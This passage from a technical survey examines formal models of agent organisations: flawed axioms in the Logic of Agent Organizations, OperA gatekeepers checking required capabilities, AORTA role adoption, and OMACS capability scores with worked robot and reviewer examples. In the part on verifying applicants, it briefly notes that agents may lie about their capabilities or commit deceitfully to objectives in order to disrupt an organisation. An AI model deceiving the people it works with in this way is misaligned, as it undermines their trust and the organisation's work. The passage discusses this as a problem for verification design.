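Missing capability premises also cause problems outside the formulas about roles. Under A4, an agent with the capabilities for φ and for ψ has the capability for both together. Ana controls d, so she can bring about "delivered or approved" by delivering, and "not delivered, or approved" by not delivering. Together, these two results are equivalent to "approved", so by A4 she would again be able to approve a route without being supervisor.

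A4 comes from Dignum and Dignum's earlier definition, without roles, which let an agent combine any formulas it could make true, even d with its negation. A4 held under that definition, but because a contradiction implies every formula, an agent that controlled a single fact also had the capability for every result except logical truths. Their later definition removes this absurdity by admitting only consistent combinations, but A4 no longer follows. It holds only where the agent can make both results true by compatible choices.

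The corresponding rules for attempts (A5) and successful action (T1) fail in the same example, and T1 also reintroduces the sunrise problem. Suppose Ana influences every transition and the sun will rise whatever she does. She sees to it that the parcel is delivered or the sun rises, and also that the parcel is undelivered or the sun rises. By T1, she sees to it that the sun rises. Both rules hold if we add the premise that the agent has the capability for the combined result.

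The most damaging axiom is A9, which says that an agent with the ability to bring about φ and ψ together has the ability to bring about each of them. The tradition of Pörn gave up the corresponding inference for successful action, and the argument about 2 + 2 = 4 applies here too. Rule R3 allows equivalent results to be exchanged, so with A9 an agent with any ability at all also has the ability to bring about 2 + 2 = 4. By A20, ability implies capability, but by A1 no agent has a capability for a logical truth. The printed axioms therefore imply that no agent has any ability. The remedy is again to add a capability premise, so that an agent with the ability to bring about φ and ψ together has the ability to bring about φ if it also has the capability for φ. This excludes 2 + 2 = 4 and keeps every ordinary case.

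A6, a similar rule for initiative, does not follow from a premise about one agent alone. Suppose one player of a role attempts φ and another attempts ψ, neither has the capability for both, and nobody delegates anything. The role then has the initiative for each result but not for the two together.

### Who holds the power to delegate

Definition 17 of LAO, the rule of delegation, gives the power to put a lower role in charge to the agent *in its role*. A27 is meant to express the same power as an axiom, but gives it to the agent itself:

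incharge(r, φ) ∧ r ≤ q → some a plays r and Cₐ incharge(q, φ)

The difference matters if Ana is both supervisor and driver. Under Definition 17, she can put the mechanic in charge of a task when acting as supervisor. Under A27, the capability is her own, so by A11 she can also do this when acting as driver.

A27 looks like a remnant of the role-free versions. In 2006, Dignum and Dignum had no roles to attach the power to, so rank alone gave an agent the capability to make a lower-ranked agent responsible for a task. The 2007 paper kept this rule, which did not require the superior to be responsible for the task first. Replacing Cₐ with Cₐᵣ in A27 removes the conflict. The corrected axiom follows from Definition 17, because a role in charge of something always has a player.

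Both formulas have a deeper problem, which is that it is not clear that an agent can control who is in charge. Capabilities range over domain facts such as d, v and p, but whether the driver is in charge of delivery depends on the organisation's separate list of objectives, Obj. An agent has the capability for φ only if some formula about the facts it controls logically implies φ. No consistent statement about parcels, vans and routes implies that the driver is in charge of delivery, since the definitions leave Obj free to vary. On a strict reading, then, nobody has the capability to put any role in charge of anything.

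This is worse than a missing power, because Definition 17 requires the power to exist. Suppose the supervisor is in charge of delivery.

1. A role in charge has the initiative, so somebody plays it, say Ana.
2. Every role ranks above itself, because the dependency relation is reflexive.
3. By Definition 17, with the supervisor as both roles, Ana as supervisor has the capability to put the supervisor in charge of delivery.
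4. On the strict reading nobody has such a capability.

So no role can be in charge of anything in any model, and the theory of delegation has no subject matter.

A modeller can avoid this by adding domain facts that record assignments, such as k, which stands for "the driver is in charge of delivery". The model must then keep the driver's objectives in line with k, and "implies" must mean "implies in every state of this model". If the post of supervisor adds control over k, Ana can delegate as intended. The description of the gas market lists no such facts, although every delegation by the trader depends on one.

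The extra facts would also let any supervisor cancel their own duties, because step 3 gives each role's player control over the fact that its own role is in charge, and control over a fact includes control over its negation. Limiting Definition 17 to cases in which r and q are different roles prevents this. The larger difficulty is conceptual, since LAO keeps an organisation's structure apart from the facts that its members change, but delegating changes the structure. LAO has to add such official changes one fact at a time, whereas theories of institutional power start from them.

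### What a group of role players can do

An organisation exists to achieve things that no member could achieve alone, so LAO also defines the capabilities of groups. For a set of agents V in a set of roles U, Definition 11 requires some a in V and some r in U with an available formula ψ such that

w ⊨ ψ → φ

The letter *w* should not be there. With it, the implication has to hold only in the current state, and an implication is true whenever its first part is false. Suppose Ana is a driver and the parcel has not been delivered yet. "Delivered" is false, so "if delivered, then approved" is true, and any group that includes Ana as driver is capable of approving the route, and even of making the parcel both delivered and undelivered. In general, a group in which one role player controls one fact is capable of every result that is false in some state, because either the fact or its negation is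 false in the current state.

The definition of capability for groups without roles, on which the definition for organisations depends, contains the same misprint. Read literally, it makes any organisation with one member who controls one fact capable of everything it could sensibly desire, so being "successful" adds nothing to being "well-defined". This is clearly a slip, since neither the definition for single agents nor the 2007 definition for groups has a *w*.

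Without the *w*, a different fault appears. A group is capable only of what some member could do alone. Suppose Ana is supervisor and Ben is mechanic, and the firm wants the route approved and the van repaired. Ana controls d and p in her role, and Ben controls d and v in his, so together they control everything needed. But Definition 11 requires one agent in one role whose formulas imply the whole result, and neither qualifies.

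The definition for groups without roles does combine what members control, but it leaves out p, which only the post of supervisor provides. So one definition keeps the role-given capability but cannot combine it with Ben's, and the other combines capabilities but loses the one that the post provides. A definition that does both collects everything that each agent in V controls in each role it plays from U:

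cr(V,U,w) = the union of cr(a,r,w) for all a in V and r in U such that a plays r in w

The formulas available to the group then come from this pooled set ({d, p, v} in the example) and include "approved and repaired". The same change lets one person combine powers from two posts.

The gas market example needs this repair. Dignum and Dignum call the market under the monopolist a good organisation, and their definition of a good organisation uses Definition 11. If only the misprint is corrected, no group of role players is capable of providing gas, because the trader, the shipper and the local transport manager each control only one of the three necessary facts. The market is then not a good organisation, but pooling restores the result they intended.

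### Initiative without limits

Dignum and Dignum use A24 to tie the agent's conduct to the purpose of its role:

Hₐᵣφ → Iᵣφ

In words, if an agent attempts φ in role r, then r has the initiative for φ. The paper takes this to mean that agents in a role only do things that support the role's objectives. This would let an analyst predict something about an organisation from its roles, without knowing who fills them.

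The axiom is true, but it doesn't restrict anyone. A role has the initiative if one of its players makes the attempt at some point, and in CTL* "at some point" includes the present. Suppose Ben, working as driver, spends the afternoon repairing the van, which is only the mechanic's job. He attempts v as driver, so a player of that role attempts v at some point, and the driver has the initiative for v. Ben's attempt has created the initiative that was supposed to authorise it. Any other attempt would do the same, whatever the role is for. A23, the same rule for successful action, doesn't restrict anyone either. Dignum and Dignum had already listed its counterpart without roles in 2007, that whoever sees to something is responsible for it.

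Replacing Iᵣφ with the stronger condition that r is in charge of φ would forbid too much. Every attempt in LAO includes any side effects within the agent's capabilities, so a driver whose delivery also leaves the van at another depot would have to be in charge of moving the van. A milder rule would let an agent act in a role only while it attempts at least one of the role's objectives. This would exclude loading the van, which is not yet an attempt to deliver because an attempt concerns only the next state. Adding a premise would not fix this fault, because the model would have to represent an act's purpose to allow loading and exclude Ben's afternoon of repairs. LAO deliberately leaves purpose out by treating agents as black boxes.

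Initiative is also too weak to guarantee that work gets done. Dignum and Dignum state that in a good organisation, if a role has the initiative for φ, the organisation will eventually attempt φ. The 2007 version has a stronger result, that φ will eventually be true. Suppose the liberalised gas market has the facts needed for delegation. The trader puts the shipper in charge of providing gas, the shipper puts the trader in charge, and they repeat this for ever, while the local transport manager keeps passing the same task to the shipper. Each role always has the initiative, because attempting to delegate is enough to have it. The three are jointly able to provide gas, but nobody ever attempts to.

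A strict hierarchy does not prevent this either, since every role ranks above itself and a supervisor can keep reassigning a task to the role of supervisor. The promised result needs at least two further conditions: delegation must never return to a role that has already had the task, and attempts to delegate must not keep failing forever. The liberalised gas market does not guarantee the first condition, because each of its three roles can call on the other two.

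## Required capabilities as obligations checked on admission

The Logic of Agent Organizations rules out any state in which an unqualified agent holds a role, so nobody has to find out who is qualified. OperA, a framework from Virginia Dignum's 2004 doctoral thesis, treats joining an organisation as a process in which an agent applies for a role, a gatekeeper decides on the application, and the two sides agree on terms.

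### Roles, contracts and the gatekeeper

OperA describes an organisation in three models. The organisational model contains the roles and the patterns of interaction that the designer wants. The social model records which agents play which roles, and on what terms. The interaction model records what these agents agree with one another as they work. Only the organisational model exists before any agents arrive, and many sets of agents can populate it.

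Vázquez-Salceda, Dignum and Dignum (2005), in *Organizing Multiagent Systems*, take over this side of OperA and illustrate it with a member of a conference's programme committee. The role has the following parts:

- **Objective:** the paper has a review.
- **Sub-objectives:** the member has read the paper, written a report and got it to the organisers.
- **Rights:** access to the conference management program.
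- **Norms:** the member must understand English, review an assigned paper before the deadline, and refuse a colleague's paper as soon as possible.
- **Type:** external, which means that agents built by outsiders may apply. Institutional roles, which keep the organisation running, usually go to agents that the organisation's own designers wrote.

An agent that takes a role enters into a social contract of the form (a, r, CC), where a is the agent, r the role and CC a set of clauses. The enactment relation in the Logic of Agent Organizations records only the pair (a, r), and OperA adds the clauses. In *An Organization-oriented Model for Agent Societies*, Dignum, Meyer and colleagues (2002) compare the contract to a labour contract and say that it must cover the roles, the rules and interactions involved, the period, the price or other conditions, and the sanctions. If the contract has no clauses,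 the agent accepts the role exactly as the organisational model describes it. Otherwise the terms may differ between players, so one reviewer could agree to take at most three papers while another sets no limit.

A case at a Dutch insurance company gives some support for individual terms. The company had built a shared repository for its experts on non-life insurance, but a survey after about a year found that they hardly used it. *An Agent-Mediated Approach to the Support of Knowledge Sharing in Organizations* (Dignum, Dignum and Meyer, 2004) reports that the experts preferred to share knowledge within a trusted group, on conditions negotiated for each case. This is better evidence for negotiated dealings between members than for negotiated entry, but OperA uses contracts for both.

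The gatekeeper negotiates for the organisation. In 2005 the gatekeeper was one of several supporting roles for organisations built as networks, but in later papers every OperA organisation must have one. The organisation's designer programs it, because an outsider could hardly be trusted to decide which agents to admit. For years OperA had no worked-out way to state what the gatekeeper should check. In 2002, Dignum and colleagues wrote that matching agents to roles would need a way to describe capabilities independently of how an agent was built, and left this to further research.

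### Four kinds of required capability

Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues (2012), in *Agreeing on Role Adoption in Open Organisations*, supplied such a description. A role may require an agent to be

- *able to do* something, that is, to carry out an action;
- *able to perceive* some aspect of the environment;
- *able to say* something, such as a piece of information, a question or a request;
- *able to achieve* a goal.

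They chose these four to match a common picture of an intelligent agent as one that reacts to its surroundings, pursues goals and communicates with others. In the Logic of Agent Organizations, capability means control over a fact, which corresponds only to "able to achieve".

Each requirement is then defined as an obligation. For a role r and a situation p,

cap*ᵣ*(ableToPerceive, p) ≡ O*ᵣ*(ableToPerceive(p))

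and the definitions for the other three kinds have the same form. O*ᵣ* expresses an obligation on whoever plays r. It starts when the agent takes the role and ends when the agent leaves it. This makes it a maintenance obligation, a duty to keep something true, whereas a duty to review a paper ends once the review is done.

In the logic behind OperA's contracts, an obligation marks the states in which an agent fails to meet it as violations, to which sanctions may apply, but does not exclude those states. An agent can therefore hold a role without a required capability, but it is in breach while it does so. The same applies if it loses the capability after taking the role. In *A Framework for Organization-Aware Agents*, Jensen, Dignum and Villadsen (2017) call control that makes an action impossible *regimentation*, and control that leaves it possible but tries to deter it *regulation*. By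 these definitions, a required capability in OperA is regulation, unlike the entry condition in the Logic of Agent Organizations, which is regimentation.

An agent that lacks a required capability often cannot acquire it. For example, a robot without a colour camera cannot give itself one. An obligation to have a capability therefore makes more sense as a standard by which the organisation judges its members than as an instruction to them. The programme committee's norm about understanding English was already such a standard in 2005.

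Since the obligation binds only agents that already play the role, it cannot keep anyone out. For that, Aldewereld and colleagues need another norm, addressed to the gatekeeper:

F*gatekeeper*(admitted(a, r) | some c in cap(r) is not in cap(a))

The gatekeeper may not admit agent a to role r if r requires a capability that a lacks. This norm comes closest to the strict entry condition, but it is still a norm, and its effect depends on how the designer programs the gatekeeper and on what the gatekeeper knows about a.

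Aldewereld and colleagues distinguish required capabilities from role rights, which are OperA's version of role-given capabilities. The committee member's access to the conference program is a right, so an agent does not need it before joining. They do not sort rights into kinds or give them a definition like the one for requirements, so their account is much more detailed about what an agent must bring than about what it gains.

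The designer decides how much a role requires. Aldewereld and colleagues describe a trade-off in which demanding less of entrants leaves them more autonomy but allows fewer guarantees about how the organisation as a whole will behave. A role that requires only the ability to achieve a goal leaves the method open, while a role that also requires certain actions and perceptions excludes agents that would reach the goal in another way. Even a long list of requirements guarantees rather little, because a capable agent may still do nothing. Such a list removes inability as a cause of failure, but it also shrinks the pool of candidates.

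### Admission in Blocks World for Teams

Aldewereld and colleagues use Blocks World for Teams, a simulated environment developed for studying teamwork between people, programs and robots. It consists of rooms that contain coloured blocks and are connected by halls. A team of robots must bring blocks to a drop zone in a given order of colours. A robot sees the blocks in a room only after entering it, and only one robot fits in a room at a time. Robots cannot see each other, but they can send messages. A block put down in a hall disappears.

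The organisation has two external roles. Searchers check all the rooms and report each block's location and colour. Deliverers pick up the right blocks and take them to the drop zone, and they must tell the others which blocks they have put there. The roles depend on each other, since deliverers need the reports and searchers need somebody to move the blocks. A norm forbids searchers from entering an occupied room, but it has no effect in this environment because the simulation already keeps them out.

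The admission protocol comes from *Programming Role Enactment through Reflection* (Van Riemsdijk, Dignum and colleagues, 2011). An exclamation mark before a message stands for a request, a question mark for a question and a colon for a statement. Suppose a program called bot1 controls a robot and applies for the role of searcher, which requires one capability of each kind.

1. The program bot1 sends the gatekeeper the request !rea(bot1, searcher), which means that it wants to play the role.
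2. The gatekeeper looks up the role's requirements and asks about the first, ?cap(bot1, ableToDo(goTo(Place))), which is whether bot1 can go to a given place.
3. If it can, bot1 replies with :cap and the name of the capability. Otherwise it replies with :notCap.
4. The gatekeeper asks in the same way whether bot1 can perceive the colour of a block, send other agents information about blocks, and achieve the goal of having checked all the rooms.
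5. If bot1 has confirmed all four, the gatekeeper concludes that it can play the role and sends :rea(bot1, searcher), which tells bot1 that it is now a searcher. After a single negative reply, the gatekeeper rejects the request.

OperA's standard gatekeeper is less strict. Its role description includes the objective of processing admissions but does not specify how to do this, so the gatekeeper may accept anyone who applies. The designer can add sub-objectives, such as requesting capabilities, checking them and requesting credentials, or the norm against admitting unqualified agents.

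Aldewereld and colleagues state that they tested their ideas and formal definitions in this environment, but they give no figures, such as a comparison of teams with and without a gatekeeper. The example shows that a designer can write down the requirements and the protocol for a small organisation, but not that the team then delivers blocks faster.

### Admitting agents that fall short

Rejecting every agent that lacks even one required capability may leave roles empty. Aldewereld and colleagues call this rule impractical in realistic situations and suggest several ways to relax it.

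One option is to require a minimum number of capabilities. This is easy to apply, but it treats all capabilities as equally important. With a threshold of three out of four, the gatekeeper would admit a searcher that can explore every room but cannot tell anybody what it found. Another option is to mark some capabilities as priorities that every player must have. This avoids the problem if the designer chooses the priorities well.

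The gatekeeper can also keep the strict rule and offer the applicant a different role. If bot1 cannot recognise colours, it cannot be a searcher, but the gatekeeper might suggest that it become a deliverer. Searchers report the colour and place of each block, so a deliverer can go to a particular block and pick it up without seeing its colour. However, a deliverer that cannot recognise colours has no way to notice if those reports are wrong.

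Finally, a team could fill one role, with the required capabilities spread among its members. Aldewereld and colleagues leave this to further research, and it is harder than combining the members' lists of capabilities. Suppose a role requires seeing colours and sending messages, and one robot can do only the first and another only the second. Together they have both capabilities, but they cannot report a colour because the robot that sees it cannot tell the other.

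Lower thresholds also conflict with the definition of required capabilities as obligations. If the gatekeeper admits an agent with three of the four capabilities, the agent breaches the fourth obligation as soon as it takes on the role. Aldewereld and colleagues relax the gatekeeper's norm but not the obligations on the player. OperA's social contract could resolve this with a clause releasing the agent from the requirement.

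If deliverers must report the blocks they have dropped, the role should presumably also require the ability to send such reports. Aldewereld and colleagues mention this link between a role's norms and its required capabilities as a topic for later work. Until someone works it out, the designer has to make sure by hand that every duty has a matching required capability.

### Finding out what an applicant can do

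In the basic protocol, the gatekeeper relies on the applicant's own account of what it can do. This account can be wrong because the agent does not know its capabilities, or because it lies.

An agent can report its capabilities truthfully only if it can inspect itself. In the short paper *Reflection about Capabilities for Role Enactment*, van Riemsdijk, Dignum and colleagues (2011) proposed that agents should reflect on their capabilities through their beliefs, but noted that having a capability still needed a precise definition. Their longer paper of the same year gave a definition and showed how to program this kind of reflection in GOAL, a language for agents with explicit beliefs and goals. As Jensen and colleagues describe it, a GOAL agent counts as able to achieve a goal if that goal appears in the conditions of its action rules and modules. An agent with a library of plans counts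 as able if at least one plan responds to the goal.

These tests take little computation, since the agent only has to search its own program. They establish that the agent has a method, but the method may not work. A robot whose only plan for checking all the rooms stops at the first locked door would still truthfully report the capability.

Aldewereld and colleagues list several checks for applicants whose own claims about their capabilities are not sufficient. An applicant could present a certificate from a trusted third party, which may have tested it in advance. They consider this easy and effective, but it requires a third party that is able to test the agent. The gatekeeper could instead arrange a trial run before admitting the agent to the real team. This needs no third party, but it takes time and a safe place to make mistakes, and the agent may behave differently after admission.

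The gatekeeper could also rely on the agent's reputation, and there is a large literature on how to calculate it. This takes little work if the community already keeps records, but a newcomer has no record to check. Another option is to ask for the essential parts of the agent's code and use model checking, which systematically searches a program's possible behaviour, to see whether the agent has the capability. Aldewereld and colleagues regard this as probably the least attractive method because it is far more complex than the others. It also fits badly with open systems, where the members' code is not public.

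The organisation monitors how its members perform after admission and uses the record when they apply for the same role again. Monitoring can reveal what the other checks missed, but only after the agent has had a chance to do damage. Aldewereld and colleagues therefore make the amount of monitoring depend on how sensitive the application is and what else prevents forbidden actions. A failure is also ambiguous, because a searcher that never reports a block may be unable to send messages or may not bother to.

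All of these checks are proposals. Aldewereld and colleagues do not test them against dishonest applicants or compare their costs.

### How an agent decides to take a role

The applicant must also decide whether it wants the role. AORTA (Adding Organizational Reasoning to Agents) is a component that a programmer can attach to an existing agent to let it make such decisions. The agent keeps its own beliefs and goals, and AORTA adds beliefs about the organisation and rules for acting on those beliefs.

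In the version by Jensen and colleagues from 2017, the decision has two stages. A role first becomes an option if the agent knows of it, does not already play it, and can achieve at least one of its main objectives:

cap(a) ∩ Obj(r) ≠ ∅

The strict entry condition requires everything on the role's list, whereas here one match is enough. The agent's programmer writes a separate rule that then determines whether the agent takes on the role. In one example, a public authority invites bids to build a bridge. An agent called Eve is able to play both bidder and evaluator. Her rule for the evaluator role requires the goal of evaluating bids, which she has, so she becomes an evaluator.

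An earlier paper, *The AORTA Architecture* by Jensen, Dignum and Villadsen, helps explain why a single match might be enough. In its example, medics and police officers arrive at a fight between football fans. A medic has to find the injured, save them, and get anyone who blocks the way removed. Medics depend on officers for the removal, so a rule that required all three capabilities would turn away a good medic who cannot move an angry fan. But requiring only one match also admits an agent that can find the injured but not save them, and medics have no other role to hand that task to. Jensen and Dignum (2014), in *AORTA*, had used a stricter example, in which an agent takes a role only if it believes it can perform the whole role. They also pointed out that a deceitful agent may commit to an objective it knows it cannot achieve, to disrupt the organisation or for its own ends.

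AORTA does not work with the gatekeeper as it stands. When Eve takes the role of evaluator, AORTA adds this to her own beliefs about the organisation and lets her tell the others, but nobody has to agree. Jensen and colleagues deliberately leave out any central body that holds the official record, and accept that agents may disagree about who plays what. For AORTA to work with a gatekeeper, taking a role would have to become a request, and they mention linking it to a shared object in the environment as future work.

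Their translation of OperA into AORTA's simpler vocabulary also loses much of the 2012 account. It drops role rights and considers only capabilities to achieve something. An obligation in AORTA is a duty to bring something about by a deadline, and it lapses once the agent has done so. An obligation to be able to perceive colours would therefore lapse immediately for an agent that can already perceive them when it takes on the role, even though the original definition was meant to require that the agent remain able to.

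Jensen and colleagues implemented an early version of AORTA in Jason, a programming platform for agents, and published the code. That version covers roles, objectives and coordination between agents, but not norms. The 2017 version adds obligations with deadlines, but they had not yet implemented it at publication. They evaluate it by working through the bridge example on paper. Three agents bid, one of them late, and Eve's rules lead her to skip the late bid and choose a winner from the other two. The example shows how the rules for obligations work together, but it does not test the judgement of capabilities, because Jensen and colleagues assume that the bidders can submit bids and that Eve can do everything her role requires.

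## Capability as a score, and the assignment of agents to roles

A gatekeeper with a list of required capabilities can tell which applicants qualify for a role, but not which of them would play it best. This matters particularly for robots, because their hardware often fails gradually. A robot with a scratched lens can still search a building, but less reliably. In *A capabilities-based model for adaptive organizations*, DeLoach, Oyenan and Matson (2008) treat capability as a number between 0 and 1. Their Organization Model for Adaptive Computational Systems (OMACS) is meant for teams that reassign their own members at runtime when a new goal appears or a member breaks down, in situations the designer did not foresee.

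### From single capabilities to a value for the team

An OMACS organisation has goals, roles, agents and capabilities, which three functions connect:

- achieves(r, g) is a number from 0 to 1 for how well role r achieves goal g.
- requires(r) is the set of capabilities that role r requires. It contains at least one.
- possesses(a, c) is a number from 0 to 1 for the quality of agent a's capability c, where 0 means that the agent lacks it.

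A capability here can be a sensor, a gripper, access to a resource, or the ability to carry out a plan, so the term covers more than control over a fact.

Each role has a function that turns these numbers into capable(a, r), a score for how well agent a can play role r. The designer may write this function, and the default is

capable(a, r) = 0, if possesses(a, c) = 0 for any c in requires(r);

capable(a, r) = the average of possesses(a, c) over all c in requires(r), otherwise.

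If a single required capability is absent, the score is therefore 0, however good the others are. DeLoach and colleagues impose a similar rule on every scoring function, including those that designers write themselves:

capable(a, r) > 0 if and only if possesses(a, c) > 0 for every c in requires(r).

This is a numerical version of the entry condition in the Logic of Agent Organizations, except that an agent can qualify with only a very slight degree of a required capability.

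The "if and only if" is slightly too strong for their purposes. They suggest that a designer might consider only robots with a mobility of at least 0.5 as searchers. But a robot with a mobility of 0.3 has every required capability to some degree, so its score must be positive under the rule, and the designer cannot use the score to exclude it. The rule should require only that any agent with a positive score has every required capability.

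The score for playing a role in order to achieve a particular goal is a product:

potential(a, r, g) = achieves(r, g) × capable(a, r).

An assignment is a set of triples (a, r, g), each meaning that agent a plays role r to achieve goal g. Every triple must have a positive potential, and only one agent at a time may pursue a given goal. By default, the value of an assignment is the sum of the potentials of its triples. Designers can replace this sum, and they can add policies, such as "an agent may play only one role at a time", that rule out some assignments.

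### Three robots and two roles

DeLoach and colleagues motivate the model with a search and rescue team. Suppose such a team has three robots and two goals, searching an area and rescuing a victim. The searcher role requires sensing and mobility, and the rescuer role requires lifting and mobility. Each role fully achieves its own goal and does nothing for the other, and each robot may play only one role. The last two columns contain the resulting default scores.

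| Robot | Sensing | Mobility | Lifting | As searcher | As rescuer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bot1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| bot2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| bot3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Without a gripper, bot3 cannot be the rescuer, although a plain average would have given it a score of 0.3 for that role. Four assignments fill both roles. If bot3's sensor degrades from 0.9 to 0.5, its score as a searcher falls from 0.75 to 0.55.

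| Searcher | Rescuer | Value at first | Value after the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| bot1 | bot2 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| bot2 | bot1 | 1.45 | **1.45** |
| bot3 | bot1 | **1.50** | 1.30 |
| bot3 | bot2 | 1.35 | 1.15 |

At first the best assignment sends bot3 to search and bot1 to rescue. Bot1 is also the best searcher, but the team would lose more by giving up its best rescuer. After the damage, bot2 takes over the search and bot3 is idle, although bot3 could still search. Bot3 keeps the search role as long as its sensing stays above 0.8.

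Without the policy of one role per robot, bot1 would take both roles for a value of 1.55, because the default sum does not account for the fact that a robot cannot search one building and carry a victim out of another at the same time.

The default average also behaves oddly near zero. If bot3's sensing fell to 0.01, the robot would be practically blind, but its score as a searcher would still be 0.305, higher than that of a robot with 0.3 for both sensing and mobility. If its sensing then dropped to 0, its score would fall at once to 0. Zhong and DeLoach (2010), in *Integrating Performance Factors into an Organization Model for Multiagent Systems*, later use a geometric mean and call it the standard function in OMACS. For two capabilities, this is the square root of their product. The nearly blind robot then scores about 0.08, and the score approaches 0 smoothly as the sensor fails.

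### Searching for the best assignment

The general algorithm of DeLoach and colleagues finds the best assignment by trying everything. It lists every pair of a goal and a role that can achieve it, forms all sets of such pairs, matches them with capable agents, discards whatever the policies forbid, and keeps the assignment with the highest value. In the worst case, the number of candidates is on the order of

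2^(agents × goals × roles).

The three robots have twelve possible triples, which gives 2¹², or 4,096, sets. Only five of the triples have a positive potential, which leaves 32 sets to check, but larger teams soon have too many sets for this method to be practical.

Policies can reduce the number of assignments to search. In an example by DeLoach and colleagues, an agent can play five roles, each of which achieves three goals. Without policies, the agent has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible sets of assignments, and four such agents have over 10¹⁸ combinations. The researchers state that limiting each agent to one role at a time reduces these numbers to 15 and 50,625. But those figures also assume that each agent pursues exactly one goal. An agent limited only to one role could pursue any combination of that role's three goals, which gives 36 possibilities, including doing nothing.

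They found that the algorithm ran faster with the policy than without it. A version that generated only permitted combinations, instead of generating all of them and deleting most, was another order of magnitude faster on organisations of what they call reasonable size. They also tried greedy algorithms, which make one assignment at a time and don't revise earlier ones. These took little computation and generally produced adequate organisations.

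The full search also ignores the losses caused by changing roles. A robot halfway through a long calculation loses its work if it is reassigned, and the default value doesn't reflect this. In the example, the team would replace bot3 with bot2 for an improvement of any size. Choosing the best reorganisation for the long run is harder still. DeLoach and colleagues cite a proof that it is NEXP-complete in general, which means that no algorithm can solve all large cases in a practical amount of time. They therefore let designers write rules for foreseeable cases, such as replacing a failed agent with a particular capable one, and the general algorithm runs only if these rules fail.

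### A battlefield with five sensors

DeLoach and colleagues demonstrated OMACS in a simulated information system for a military commander. The system had eleven goals, eleven roles, eleven capabilities and thirteen agents. Five of the agents each read one sensor, and the others did tasks such as finding suitable sensors, merging their data and checking the results. Four sensors were on the ground, with an accuracy of 75% and a delay of five minutes. The fifth was airborne, with an accuracy of 95% and a delay of fifteen minutes.

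The commander asked for the location and type of all enemy vehicles in an area. Using ground sensors 1, 2 and 3, the system found a tank, a truck and a launcher. The researchers then made sensor 2 fail. The system replaced it with airborne sensor 5, switched to a merging agent that could combine data from different types of sensor, and found the same three vehicles. The commander then demanded answers within eight minutes, which ruled out the airborne sensor. The system replaced it with ground sensor 4 and returned to the original merging agent, but no longer detected the tank.

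This shows that a team can recover from a failure without human help, but it is weak evidence for graded scores, because every score in the demonstration was either 0 or 1. The system weighed coverage, accuracy and speed when it chose sensors, but the agent in charge of finding them did this with a purpose-written algorithm, not with OMACS scores. DeLoach and colleagues didn't compare the system with one that used strict entry conditions.

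### Reviewers with too many papers

Zhong and DeLoach tested richer scores on a larger problem. They extended OMACS with attributes, such as an agent's workload, fatigue or stress, and with functions that describe how playing a role changes them. OMACS had used one number both to decide whether an agent may play a role and to rank the agents that qualify. In the extended model, a yes-or-no test of an agent's capabilities and attributes decides whether it may play the role, and a separate "goodness" score ranks the qualifying agents for a given goal.

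They previously set a minimum for each required capability, but later dropped this rule. A role that requires at least 0.8 for one capability and 0.5 for another excludes an agent with 0.7 for both, whom the designer may also want to admit.

In their simulated conference, 50 reviewers assessed between 40 and 120 submitted papers. Each paper got three reviews, and the conference accepted 40 papers. The reviewers were 16 tenured professors, 16 assistant professors and 18 graduate students. A full paper added 40 points to a reviewer's workload, a short paper 20 and a poster 10. The quality of a review depended on the reviewer's total load:

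total load = workload + stress − incentive.

Below 100, every review was perfect. Above 100, the quality was 100 divided by the load, so a load of 125 gave reviews of 80% quality. Poorer reviews had larger random errors in their scores, which could lead the conference to accept the wrong papers. Zhong and DeLoach ran each number of papers 10,000 times with each of four methods:

- **Random** gave each review to any capable reviewer.
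- **Round robin** gave it to the capable reviewer with the fewest papers.
- **Attributes-greedy** gave it to the reviewer who would currently write the best review.
- **Attributes-enhanced** also counted the damage to the reviews that this person already had to write.

The greedy and enhanced methods differ if, for example, a reviewer would review one paper perfectly but two papers at 90% quality each. The greedy method credits the second review with 0.9. The enhanced method credits it with the increase in total quality, which is 2 × 0.9 − 1, or 0.8.

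Round robin began to overload some reviewers at about 52 papers. Both methods that used attributes kept all reviews perfect up to about 72 papers. Beyond about 88 papers, the greedy method produced worse reviews than round robin, while the enhanced method still did better than all the others.

Zhong and DeLoach's worked example contradicts their formula, because it adds the incentive and subtracts the stress. With either set of signs, the 50 reviewers can handle around 5,000 points of workload before quality suffers. If the three types of paper are equally common, that is enough for about 70 papers, which is close to the number at which even the best method began to fail.

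In a second set of experiments, reviewers also differed in ability, with scores of 1.0 for tenured professors, 0.8 for assistant professors and 0.6 for graduate students. Zhong and DeLoach added a simple greedy method that divided a reviewer's ability score by the number of papers they already had. Both methods that used attributes kept all reviews perfect up to about 58 papers. At about 68 papers, the simple method overtook attributes-greedy in review quality, and at about 106, attributes-greedy was worse than random choice. The enhanced method kept a slight lead in review quality.

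More detailed scores can thus lead to worse assignments than a crude rule if they are combined in the wrong way. The experiments also gave scoring an advantage, because the methods with attributes ranked reviewers by the same formula the simulation used to determine the quality of their reviews. A real conference would have only estimates, and Zhong and DeLoach did not test how errors in those estimates would affect the results.

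These methods are much cheaper than a full search. For the random, round robin and simple greedy methods, the number of steps grows in proportion to

goals × agents × roles × capabilities.

For attributes-greedy, the last factor is the number of capabilities plus the number of attributes. None of the methods changes an assignment after making it, so they are fast but can miss the best solution.

### Group role assignment

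Haibin Zhu's research on role-based collaboration treats the choice of who plays each role as an optimisation problem. It uses a model called E-CARGO (environments, classes, agents, roles, groups and objects). *Role Engine Implementation for a Continuous and Collaborative Multi-Robot System* (2023) describes a process in which the participants first clarify the roles, and an evaluation then gives each agent a score for each role. These scores form a *qualification matrix*. The system then assigns the roles, and the agents play them. Zhu, Zhou and Alkins formally defined the assignment step and solved it efficiently in *Group role assignment via a Kuhn-Munkres algorithm-based solution* (2012).

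Suppose there are m agents and n roles. The qualification matrix Q has a row for each agent and a column for each role, and Q[i, j] is agent i's score for role j, between 0 and 1. A list L specifies how many players each role needs. The solution is a matrix T of the same size as Q, in which T[i, j] is 1 if agent i plays role j and 0 otherwise. The group role assignment problem is to maximise

Σᵢ Σⱼ Q[i, j] × T[i, j]

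under two conditions:

- Σᵢ T[i, j] = L[j] for every role j, so that each role has the right number of players;
- Σⱼ T[i, j] ≤ 1 for every agent i, so that no agent has more than one role.

For the three robots, Q consists of the last two columns of the first table, and L is (1, 1). The solution is the same as in OMACS. If the team needs two searchers and one rescuer, L is (2, 1), and the best assignment is bot2 and bot3 as searchers and bot1 as rescuer, with a total of 2.20.

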